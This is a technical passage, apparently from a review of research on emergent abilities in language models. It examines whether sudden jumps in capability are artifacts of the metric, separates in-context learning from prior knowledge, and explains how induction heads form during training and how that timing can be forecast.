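Schaeffer and colleagues then tested their explanation on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They gave the models two worked examples and asked them to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Measured by exact match, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. Since the outputs were identical, this part of the difference was entirely due to the metric.

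They also generated many more test problems. With the larger test sets, every model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence against the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability altogether.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly. OpenAI offered only four sizes to the public at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the rise took place in the 26-fold gap between the two largest. The public models did not include the 13-billion-parameter model, the size at which performance on three-digit addition first rose sharply.

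Brown and colleagues' scores for that task allow a rough check. If every answer has three digits and each is right independently with the same probability, then that probability is the cube root of the accuracy. This gives:

| Parameters | Exact-match accuracy | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

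Per-digit accuracy changes much less abruptly than per-answer accuracy, but its growth still speeds up. It rose by about 9 points over a 50-fold increase in size, and then by 23 points when the size doubled. These figures are approximate, because errors are not independent, some sums have four digits and GPT-3's tokens don't correspond exactly to digits. Still, they suggest that exact-match scoring explains only part of this jump.

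Token edit distance also gives a model credit for guessing the first digit of a sum from the first digits of the two numbers, which most people would not call addition. But Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model had partly learned how to add. They also searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, so memorised sums can't explain the largest model's high score.

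### The BIG-Bench analysis

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most of the other models with reported jumps, so they looked for a pattern in published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if the jumps reflected real changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. They calculated an emergence score for combinations of task, metric and model family, and found possible jumps under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-annotated list that Jason Wei had compiled appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

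The 92% figure is limited evidence that the choice of metric causes the jumps, because if most tasks use one of those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. A better test keeps the task and the model fixed and changes only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice accuracy, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score.

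"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that with so many results to search through, a few will probably look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and with about 40 metrics per task and ten model families, there are about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the total as about a million).

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also deliberately produced jumps in image models, to show that the effect is not specific to language. The error of small networks in reconstructing images fell smoothly as network size increased, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the paper counted only images reconstructed to within a fixed error. Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they received credit only for getting a whole series of characters right.

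All this is a strong reason to check any reported jump against a continuous metric. It doesn't show that jumps never happen, and Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming this. They accept that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to. Some later accounts go further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, says that underlying metrics "follow a smooth, predictable power law across scales". That describes the loss on general text well enough, but continuous metrics on several tasks have not behaved this way.

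### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Wei and colleagues had already noted that scoring by exact match can hide steady improvement on long answers. They called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur on classification tasks such as MMLU, TruthfulQA and WiC, where the model picks an option and an answer cannot be partly right.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. This can explain a sudden change on a single question. But MMLU has 14,042 questions, and as models improve they should cross the threshold on different questions at different sizes. Average accuracy would then rise gradually, even though the score on each question changes abruptly. For accuracy to stay at 25% over a wide range of sizes and then climb to 60%, models must cross the threshold on many questions within a fairly narrow range of sizes, and the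 scoring rule alone does not explain why.

The most thorough evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on more text or large models trained on less.

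On eight of the tests, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

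Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score also improved faster once the loss fell below 2.2, but it had already been improving before that, and this earlier improvement seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

This earlier improvement does not necessarily mean that the models had learned any answers. The Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options, so it also depends on how a model spreads its probability over the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.25 and the three wrong ones 0.70, 0.03 and 0.02. Its Brier score is 1.05. If it then gives all four options 0.25, it is no longer confident in a wrong answer and its score improves to 0.75, although the right answer is no more probable than before.

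So at least two multiple-choice tests have a flat stretch that a continuous metric doesn't remove. Du and colleagues write that performance then "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2, so their result supports a threshold but not a sudden leap. The figure of 2.2 has no general meaning, since the loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. A threshold in loss also shows only when the ability appeared in one family of models, not what the models learned at that point.

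### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the flat stretch. They tested 56 models on MMLU and divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They avoided the problem with the Brier score described above by using a version that depends only on the right option's share of the total probability given to the available options.

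On the easiest group of questions, performance rose with training computation, fell, and then rose again. On the hardest group, it fell first and rose later. Below the threshold, these changes roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began its second rise, because both groups were then improving.

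Wu and Lo found similar opposing trends on five BIG-Bench tasks. They suggest that performance on hard questions falls at first because the models learn something misleading. One of the hardest MMLU questions asks, in effect, which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of any option, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". They had apparently learned enough to recognise the topic but not enough to handle the negation. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to a pattern known from other neural networks, in which models first overfit as they get larger and then generalise better.

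Part of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. They were ranked by how well the models below the threshold did, and the performance of those same models was then plotted. If models grow more confident with scale without becoming more accurate, they will seem to improve on the questions they happened to get right and get worse on those they happened to get wrong. Sorting by results would then produce an "easy" group whose performance rises and a "hard" group whose performance falls. It would not as easily produce the dip in the easy group before the threshold. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting the performance of another would show how much of the effect is real.

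Their results partly support the metric argument. On a set of questions in Persian, the continuous score rose smoothly where accuracy had jumped, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict. But on MMLU and BIG-Bench's arithmetic task, the continuous score still rose sharply past the threshold.

Wu and Lo forecast the rise in accuracy using only models below the threshold. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extended both, took the average and converted it into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this predicted the rise better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to the overall accuracy. If the method holds up, these abilities can be predicted from smaller models, though not from their average scores.

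However, Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye on the finished graph, which a forecaster could not do before the jump. They also chose the shapes of the curves (a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions) to fit patterns they had already observed. Their forecasts are promising, but they did not test the method on an ability that had not yet appeared.

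### Models that differ in more than size

A comparison of model sizes is more reliable when the models differ in little else, and GPT-3's eight models are among the better-controlled sets. The smallest had 12 layers and the largest 96. All eight were trained on the same text, but with different settings. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was ten times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The largest also processed more text per update, so it made only about 94,000 updates, compared with 600,000 for the smallest.

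Any of these differences could affect when an ability appears. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem requiring many steps of reasoning may need a number of layers at least proportional to the number of steps. If so, the ability would appear once a model had enough layers, and parameter count would only be correlated with that threshold. Developers also usually train one model at each size, and Zhao and colleagues found that the random seed alone can turn a smooth trend into a jump.

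Pooling models from many developers provides far more data points, and statistical analyses of such collections have also challenged the idea of sudden jumps. But the pooled models differ in more than size. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, 2025) reports that adding other design features to model size and the number of training tokens improved predictions of test performance by 3–28% in relative terms. The share of computer code in the training text was one feature that mattered. If each family crosses a threshold at its own size, pooling the families will turn several sharp jumps into one gradual curve. A smooth curve through thousands of public models is therefore weak evidence that any single family improves smoothly.

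The largest gap concerns in-context learning itself, because most of these studies plot a few-shot score, which depends on both use of the examples and prior knowledge. Du and colleagues' tests suggest which of the two limited models on MMLU. Scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading-comprehension test with nearly the same format of worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question. Models that were still guessing on MMLU could therefore already handle prompts of that kind. They more likely lacked the knowledge that the exam demands, as Du and colleagues also suspect when they attribute the difference to difficulty.

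GPT-3's addition scores suggest a mixture. Zero-shot accuracy on three-digit sums, measured without examples in the prompt, rose from 1% at 13 billion parameters to 34% at 175 billion. Adding examples raised the larger model's accuracy by another 46 points. Some of that gain may have come from learning how to add and some from learning what kind of answer the tester wanted. Comparing model sizes cannot separate the two while the prompt stays the same.

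## Prompting experiments that separate learning from examples and prior knowledge

Researchers can distinguish between what a model already knew and what it learns from examples by keeping the model fixed and varying the prompt. They can remove the examples, or keep them and change their labels.

### Abilities without examples or instruction tuning

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) removed the examples from the prompts to test whether the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent appear in large models on their own, or only when the prompt includes examples of the task. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had classified as emergent. They used models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) with up to 175 billion parameters.

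The experiments also compared models with and without instruction tuning, a further stage of training on many tasks phrased as instructions. An instruction-tuned model may have practised tasks very like the ones in the test. The effect of scale alone is therefore easiest to see in a base model, which has had only pretraining, with no examples in the prompt.

According to Berti and colleagues' summary of the results, the models in that condition did only marginally better than guessing, except on two tasks, Hindu Knowledge and Nonsense Word Grammar. Hindu Knowledge depends on memory. Nonsense Word Grammar asks about the grammatical role of invented words, which tests command of the language rather than the ability to reason with it. Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge.

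Strict scoring could have produced some of these failures, since a base model may give the right answer in unexpected words. Lu and colleagues therefore used BERTScore accuracy, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of the target. However, no scoring method helps if the model doesn't produce an answer. A base model continues text, and it may plausibly continue a question with another question, so its zero-shot score understates its ability.

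The two exceptions also matter more than the conclusion suggests. Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude memory or grammar, so a quiz score that stays at chance in small models and rises in large ones would satisfy it. GPT-3's three-digit addition is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because accuracy rose sharply at the largest size even without examples or instruction tuning.

### Instruction tuning as implicit in-context learning

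Instruction-tuned models solve many tasks without examples, which seems to contradict the claim that examples are essential. Lu and colleagues answer that instruction tuning teaches a model to use in-context learning implicitly. On this view, the instruction "Translate into French" triggers the same process that a few translated pairs would trigger in a base model. The main evidence comes from *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025), which reports that the tasks instruction-tuned models solve without examples overlap heavily with those that models solve with examples.

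But we would expect this overlap even if the two processes were quite different. A model that knows no French will fail to translate, and one that knows French well will probably succeed, no matter how the prompt describes the task.

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025), a follow-up by three of the same authors, is more careful but has a similar weakness. They did the instruction tuning themselves, so each tuned model had a base model with identical pretraining. Across tasks, the tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's scores correlated significantly with the base model's scores when the base model was given examples. Results for a smaller LLaMA-2 and for Mistral were similar. The tuned models solved no task that the base models could not solve from examples.

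They also trained a version that writes its own worked examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model, which could use them even on tasks outside the tuning data. Training can therefore teach a model to turn an instruction into useful examples, but ordinary instruction-tuned models may not do anything equivalent internally. To test whether they do, researchers could disable the function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that examples demonstrate, and see whether the models also stop following instructions.

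### Why the reduction doesn't settle the dispute

Even if Lu and colleagues are right that every emergent ability depends on in-context learning, the jumps remain. Wei and colleagues plotted few-shot scores, so the small models in their graphs also received examples but still failed. Something about the large models let them benefit from the examples, and the question is whether it developed gradually.

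Bonial and colleagues give the explanation that follows from Lu and colleagues' work, which is that in-context learning grows more powerful with scale until it reaches a critical point where the model can solve a particular task. On this account, the growth is gradual, but each task has its own threshold. This is plausible, but it needs a measure of in-context learning's power that is independent of the tasks. Otherwise, saying that in-context learning became powerful enough for logical deduction only means that the model can now do logical deduction.

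Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, rejects the reduction of emergent abilities to in-context learning. He argues that a prompt is an input and that no input can be the sole cause of what the network does with it, so an ability that appears only with examples is still the model's. This is a good reply to the claim that such abilities are "not truly emergent", but it leaves open how quickly they develop.

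### The age of the models

The University of Bath drew much broader conclusions from the study, claiming in its press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), that language models are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grow. That prediction failed. Berti and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3, which outscored human experts with 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions, and they doubt that findings from the older models still apply.

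The narrower result could still hold despite this objection. OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, whereas Lu and colleagues' main claim concerns models that have only learned to predict text. A proper retest would give recent base models the same 22 tasks with no examples in the prompt.

The nearest evidence comes from a different test, reported in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), which gave recent base models the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The base version of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters solved 97.7% of them without examples and 96.2% with examples, so it did not need examples to do multi-step arithmetic.

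The scoring was generous, though. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, so a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score about 99%. Since 2020, some developers have also started mixing labelled task data into the later part of pretraining, so a recent base model may already have had much of the training that instruction tuning used to provide.

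### Examples with random labels

The experiments that tamper with labels ask what a model takes from examples when it has them. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative:

| Labels in the examples | "A joy from start to finish" | "Two hours I want back" | What the model can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Prior knowledge and the labels, which agree |
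| Random | either | either | Prior knowledge, since the labels carry no information |
| Flipped | negative | positive | Prior knowledge or the labels, which conflict |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | Only the examples reveal what each label means |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. So the prompt could label "A joy from start to finish" negative, and a model could still classify new reviews almost as well as with correct labels.

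Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by a further 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The model apparently used the examples to identify what sort of text to expect and which answers were available, and relied on its training for the rest.

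This result is easy to overstate. In the classification tests, several of the smaller models often did no better than chance even with correct labels, and wrong labels can't hurt a model that is already at chance. GPT-3, the only model above 13 billion parameters, was tested on just six of the datasets. When every label was wrong instead of random, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification, so its predictions depended partly on the labels.

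### Flipped and meaningless labels across model sizes

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) made the examples conflict with prior knowledge by flipping the labels in the prompt. They scored the answers against the true labels, so on a two-label task, a model that ignores the examples keeps its normal accuracy, and one that follows them falls below 50%.

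When Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped all the labels in the prompt's examples, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 over six tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models lost little accuracy and often stayed above chance. Flipping the labels could lower the GPT-3 models' accuracy to chance, but not clearly below it. The researchers conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

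Size is a doubtful explanation for some of these results. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, which had also received extra training. The paper calls all the GPT-3 models "small" because they behave alike, although the largest has 175 billion parameters. A label based on behaviour can't then explain that behaviour. The three PaLM models are a fairer comparison because they differ only in size, but three sizes are too few to show how sharp a change is.

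A gradual change could also produce a sudden reversal, for much the same reason as in the dispute over metrics. Suppose that prior knowledge favours "positive" for a review by three to one, and the flipped examples favour "negative" by two to one. The model still gives "positive" a probability of 60% and chooses it. If a larger model doubles the influence of the examples, to four to one, the probability falls to 43% and the answer reverses. Across many similar reviews, accuracy would fall sharply even though the influence of the examples had only doubled.

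Later experiments with small models are consistent with these competing influences. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), the models followed inverted labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. These rates are about chance, so the examples had weakened the models' prior knowledge without replacing it.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) seems to disagree, reporting that even models with just over a billion parameters learn flipped labels. But it counts the flipped answer as correct and measures learning by how much accuracy improves as examples are added. On a two-label task, a model with 85% normal accuracy starts at 15% by this measure, so it would gain 35 points if the examples only made it guess at random. Small models can therefore respond to flipped labels well before they reliably follow them.

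Meaningless labels remove the conflict. Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced labels such as "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", and small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. The pattern varied by task:

- On film reviews and three other tasks, even small models beat chance.
- On ETHOS, a hate-speech test, PaLM's score rose sharply between 8 and 62 billion parameters.
- On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and was well above it at 540 billion.

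The RTE result is the best candidate for a sudden jump in learning from examples, because the model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. But the evidence is weak, because each score comes from 100 test items, so a model with a true accuracy of 55% could easily score 50%, and the two largest models differ ninefold in size.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used these manipulations to separate task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples, then relies on prior knowledge. In task learning, it learns a new relation between inputs and labels. They measured recognition with random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They ran both tests, and a normal one with correct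 labels, on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, a family of models from Meta.

Task recognition was present in the smallest models and barely grew. With eight examples, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models became larger or received more examples.

Task learning did grow with model size. Small models gained little from extra examples with arbitrary labels, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The performance gap between correct and random labels is small in small models and widens in larger ones, which also limits Min and colleagues' result.

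Pan and colleagues call task learning an emergent ability, but their averages don't establish a sudden jump. Scores rise over a range of model sizes, more steeply on sentiment than on harder tests of whether one sentence implies another. An average over 16 datasets could hide a jump on any one of them, as PaLM's results on RTE suggest. The largest public GPT-3 model is again 26 times the size of the next largest. OPT's six sizes are better for this comparison, but its scores were noisy.

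The term "task learning" also overstates what the test shows. A model that learns to label good reviews 1 and bad ones 0 has learned new names for a distinction it already knew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of task recognition. In a slightly more demanding example from Bonial and colleagues, a base LLaMA 3 model with 70 billion parameters completes the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" with 12. The rule of adding one to the sum is unusual, but the model still needs to know addition.

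The distinction also helps to interpret Lu and colleagues' theory. When a prompt contains an instruction but no examples, the model has no new labelling to learn, so any implicit in-context learning must be recognition. As this would suggest, instruction tuning affects recognition and learning unequally. In Jerry Wei and colleagues' tests, it raised the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, but tuned models of every size did no better than chance at following flipped labels. Tuning had strengthened their prior knowledge more than their ability to learn from the prompt.

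### The two parts during pretraining

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both parts through training. They applied the random-label and arbitrary-label tests to checkpoints of Pythia and five other models or model families, using 1,000 items from each of 16 datasets.

Both abilities fluctuated rather than rising steadily, and they often moved in opposite directions from one checkpoint to the next, in some models more than half the time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as competition. But two quantities that fluctuate independently will also move in opposite directions about half the time, so the frequency alone is weak evidence of competition. Wang and colleagues also found that models with more intense competition ended up worse at in-context learning. The correlation was −0.59, which just misses the usual standard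 of statistical significance with the 11 models they list.

The fluctuations themselves are harder to dismiss, because the tests were large and the results are averages over five random seeds. They are evidence against the simplest gradual account, in which in-context learning only improves. They provide little evidence about sudden jumps, because the 16 checkpoints before the final one were spread evenly over training. In Pythia, the checkpoints were roughly 9,000 steps apart, much too far to locate a rapid change.

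### What examples add for current models

If models increasingly recognise tasks from an instruction alone, examples should add less on familiar tasks. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested this by asking five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories. The scores below are F1 scores, which penalise both missed articles and false alarms, and 1 is perfect:

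| Model | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were not statistically significant. The two larger Llama models did best with no examples. The smallest Llama model improved greatly with one example but lost nearly all of that gain with eight.

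The prompts probably explain some of this. One or two examples can't illustrate four categories, and Dwivedi and Soni always listed the examples in order of category, which may have biased the answers. All five models were also small or fairly old by July 2026. Dwivedi and Soni's first scoring program failed to recognise many of Llama 3.3's longer replies, and correcting it roughly tripled one of that model's scores. A similar error in other studies could easily be mistaken for a failure to learn from examples.

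The evidence from mathematics is better. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that giving Qwen2.5 models worked solutions did not improve their reasoning compared with simply asking them to reason step by step, even when stronger models had written the solutions. The models mostly ignored the examples and followed the instruction.

Examples can still help when the task is less familiar or the model has more room to improve. In the 2026 comparison of base models, examples raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's score on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, from 52% to 72%. The same model had solved nearly all the school mathematics problems without examples. But examples lowered the MedCalc scores of two smaller models from other families by more than 15 points.

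The in-context gain is therefore a poor measure of progress in strong models, since it can shrink when a model already does well without examples, as it did for GPT-3 on two-digit addition. A fairer test gives the model something it could not have seen in training. Bonial and colleagues describe a test whose prompt defines an invented idiom, "winking at pringles", as indulging in frivolity. After seeing the definition once, models could interpret new sentences that used the phrase.

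## Training checkpoints: the early jump in copying from context

To find out when a model learns to use its prompt, researchers run the same test on checkpoints saved at different points in its training. The clearest result so far is that, during a short period near the start of training, models learn to copy patterns from earlier in a text. Attention heads called induction heads do this copying, and researchers understand them better than almost any other part of a language model.

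### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains A followed by B, then some other tokens, then A again:

```
position   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
token      A   B   C   D   E   A   ?
```

An induction head makes B more likely at position 7, but it needs help from another head. At every position, an attention head calculates a "key", which works like a label. At the current position it also calculates a "query", and it attends most to the positions whose keys match that query. It then passes information from those positions to the current one. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit of two heads in different layers:

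1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from position 2 to position 1. It adds to position 2 the information that the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head calculates its keys from this added information, so the key at position 2 now means "preceded by A".
3. At position 6, the induction head's query stands for the current token, A. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head attends to B.
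4. The head passes B forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the keys in step 2 depend on the output of step 1. It works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. Because random tokens have no grammar or meaning, a model can predict the second copy only by using the first.

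A head counts as an induction head if, when a sequence is repeated, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and makes that token more likely. The share of its attention that goes to that token is called the prefix-matching score. The definition covers any circuit that produces this behaviour. GPT-2, for example, seems to have another version of the circuit, in which an earlier head passes on the position where the current token last appeared and the induction head attends to the position after it.

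### What changes during the jump

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Some were small models with one to six layers, either attention-only or with MLP layers as well. Others were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few used an altered form of attention. The jump in the in-context learning score described earlier, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, occurred between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the full-scale models and between about 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. Prefix-matching scores rose during the same period.

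The timing is much more precise for the small models, which have 200 checkpoints each, one every 50 steps. The full-scale models have about 15, and the number of steps doubles from one to the next. In most of them, one checkpoint fell at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion. Two changes that seem to coincide in these models could therefore be as much as 2 billion tokens apart.

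The jump is large enough to show up in the loss on ordinary text. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but during this jump it briefly falls faster, which leaves a small bump in the curve. A skill such as arithmetic affects too few tokens to produce a visible bump.

Olsson and colleagues also compared predictions for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump. The models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Copying explains this new mistake, whereas a general improvement in language would not.

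Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings at the time of the jump that could explain it, with one partial exception. In the small models, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the start of the jump. This may have affected when the jump came, but it can't be the whole cause, because one-layer models trained on the same schedule had no jump.

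### Evidence that induction heads cause the jump

The one-layer exception is what the circuit predicts, since a single layer has no earlier head to supply the information about the previous token. But one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the attention mechanism so that one layer would be enough:

```
new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)
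```

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. When s is close to 0, the key at B mostly describes A, so the head no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also had the jump, and two-layer models had it earlier than unmodified ones. The experiment shows that being able to match on the previous token is enough to produce the jump in a small model, but other mechanisms may also contribute in large models.

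Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times, from models at different points in training. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. Removing these heads also lowered the score in small models with MLP layers, but that result is harder to interpret because a head may affect the score mainly through what later layers do with its output.

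They did no such tests on the full-scale models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and the score rise together. That could also happen if models at this point in training are learning in general to use the output of one layer in the next, and induction heads are only one of several results. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for the other results.

### Forecasting the jump

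The formula from Aoyama and colleagues described earlier predicts the timing of the jump before training starts. They fitted it to 35 models, of which they had trained 29 themselves with different settings. The other six were Pythia models. For each one, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of prefix-matching scores and took the first bend as the onset. With B as the number of passages per batch and C as the context length in tokens, the onset comes after about e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) updates. The developers of Pythia used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, which gives:

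```
e^13.26       ≈ 574,000
1,024^0.37    ≈ 13.0
2,048^0.62    ≈ 113
updates       ≈ 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390
tokens        ≈ 390 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 0.8 billion
```

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. Even an exact match wouldn't be an independent test, because Pythia was among the models Aoyama and colleagues used to fit the formula. In tests of copying, Pythia's jump comes between steps 512 and 1,000, somewhat later than the formula predicts. Some delay is expected, because the formula estimates when attention to the right token first rises, and Aoyama and colleagues found that correct predictions come afterwards.

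A change in settings can make the jump happen earlier when training is measured in updates but later when it is measured in tokens. Doubling the batch size, for example, reduces the number of updates before the jump, but each update uses twice as much text, so the number of tokens before the jump rises by 55%.

The estimated effect of model size on when the onset occurs is almost exactly zero (p = 0.966), but based on the 95% confidence interval, a model ten times as large could reach it anywhere from about a quarter earlier to a third later.

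The correlation of 0.986 is high partly because Aoyama and colleagues calculated it on numbers of tokens, so they multiplied both the predicted and the observed number of updates by the same number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A better check is to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

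Aoyama and colleagues also ran six of the settings with three random seeds each. The next table compares the formula with the averages of those runs, converted from the logarithms they report:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates predicted by the formula | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
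| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula puts all six in the right order and is nearly exact for two of them. Its worst error is for the longest context, where the jump took almost 60% longer to arrive than predicted. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have reduced the number of updates by about a third, but it reduced them by only about a tenth. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context gives the model more repeated pairs to learn from, but also puts more tokens between the two copies, which makes the earlier one harder to find. Beyond some length, the second effect may outweigh the first and delay the jump.

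The formula is less accurate for models from other developers. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models with a context of 8,192 tokens and roughly 128 passages, or about a million tokens, per update. Here the formula gives about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens, but the jump came at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The context is four times as long as any used to fit the formula, and the slowly rising learning rate may have added to the delay.

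OLMo, the other open model family, is a similar case. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters each and dated OLMo's induction circuit to 23 billion tokens. OLMo's developers used about as many tokens per update as Pythia's, so the formula would put the onset below one billion tokens. Part of the gap may come from Xu's strict criterion, which requires a head to attend to the right token at least 50 times as much as to a typical other token. The date is also rough, because Xu's preceding checkpoint was at 10 billion tokens. Still, the date is hard to reconcile with Aoyama and colleagues' view that OLMo had probably passed the jump before its first public checkpoint.

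The jump is therefore abrupt, and nothing suggests that it depends on model size, at least between two-layer models and those with 13 billion parameters. A developer who keeps the rest of the training recipe fixed can predict fairly well how a new batch size will move the jump. With a new recipe, the developer would have to measure the jump at least once and adjust the constant.

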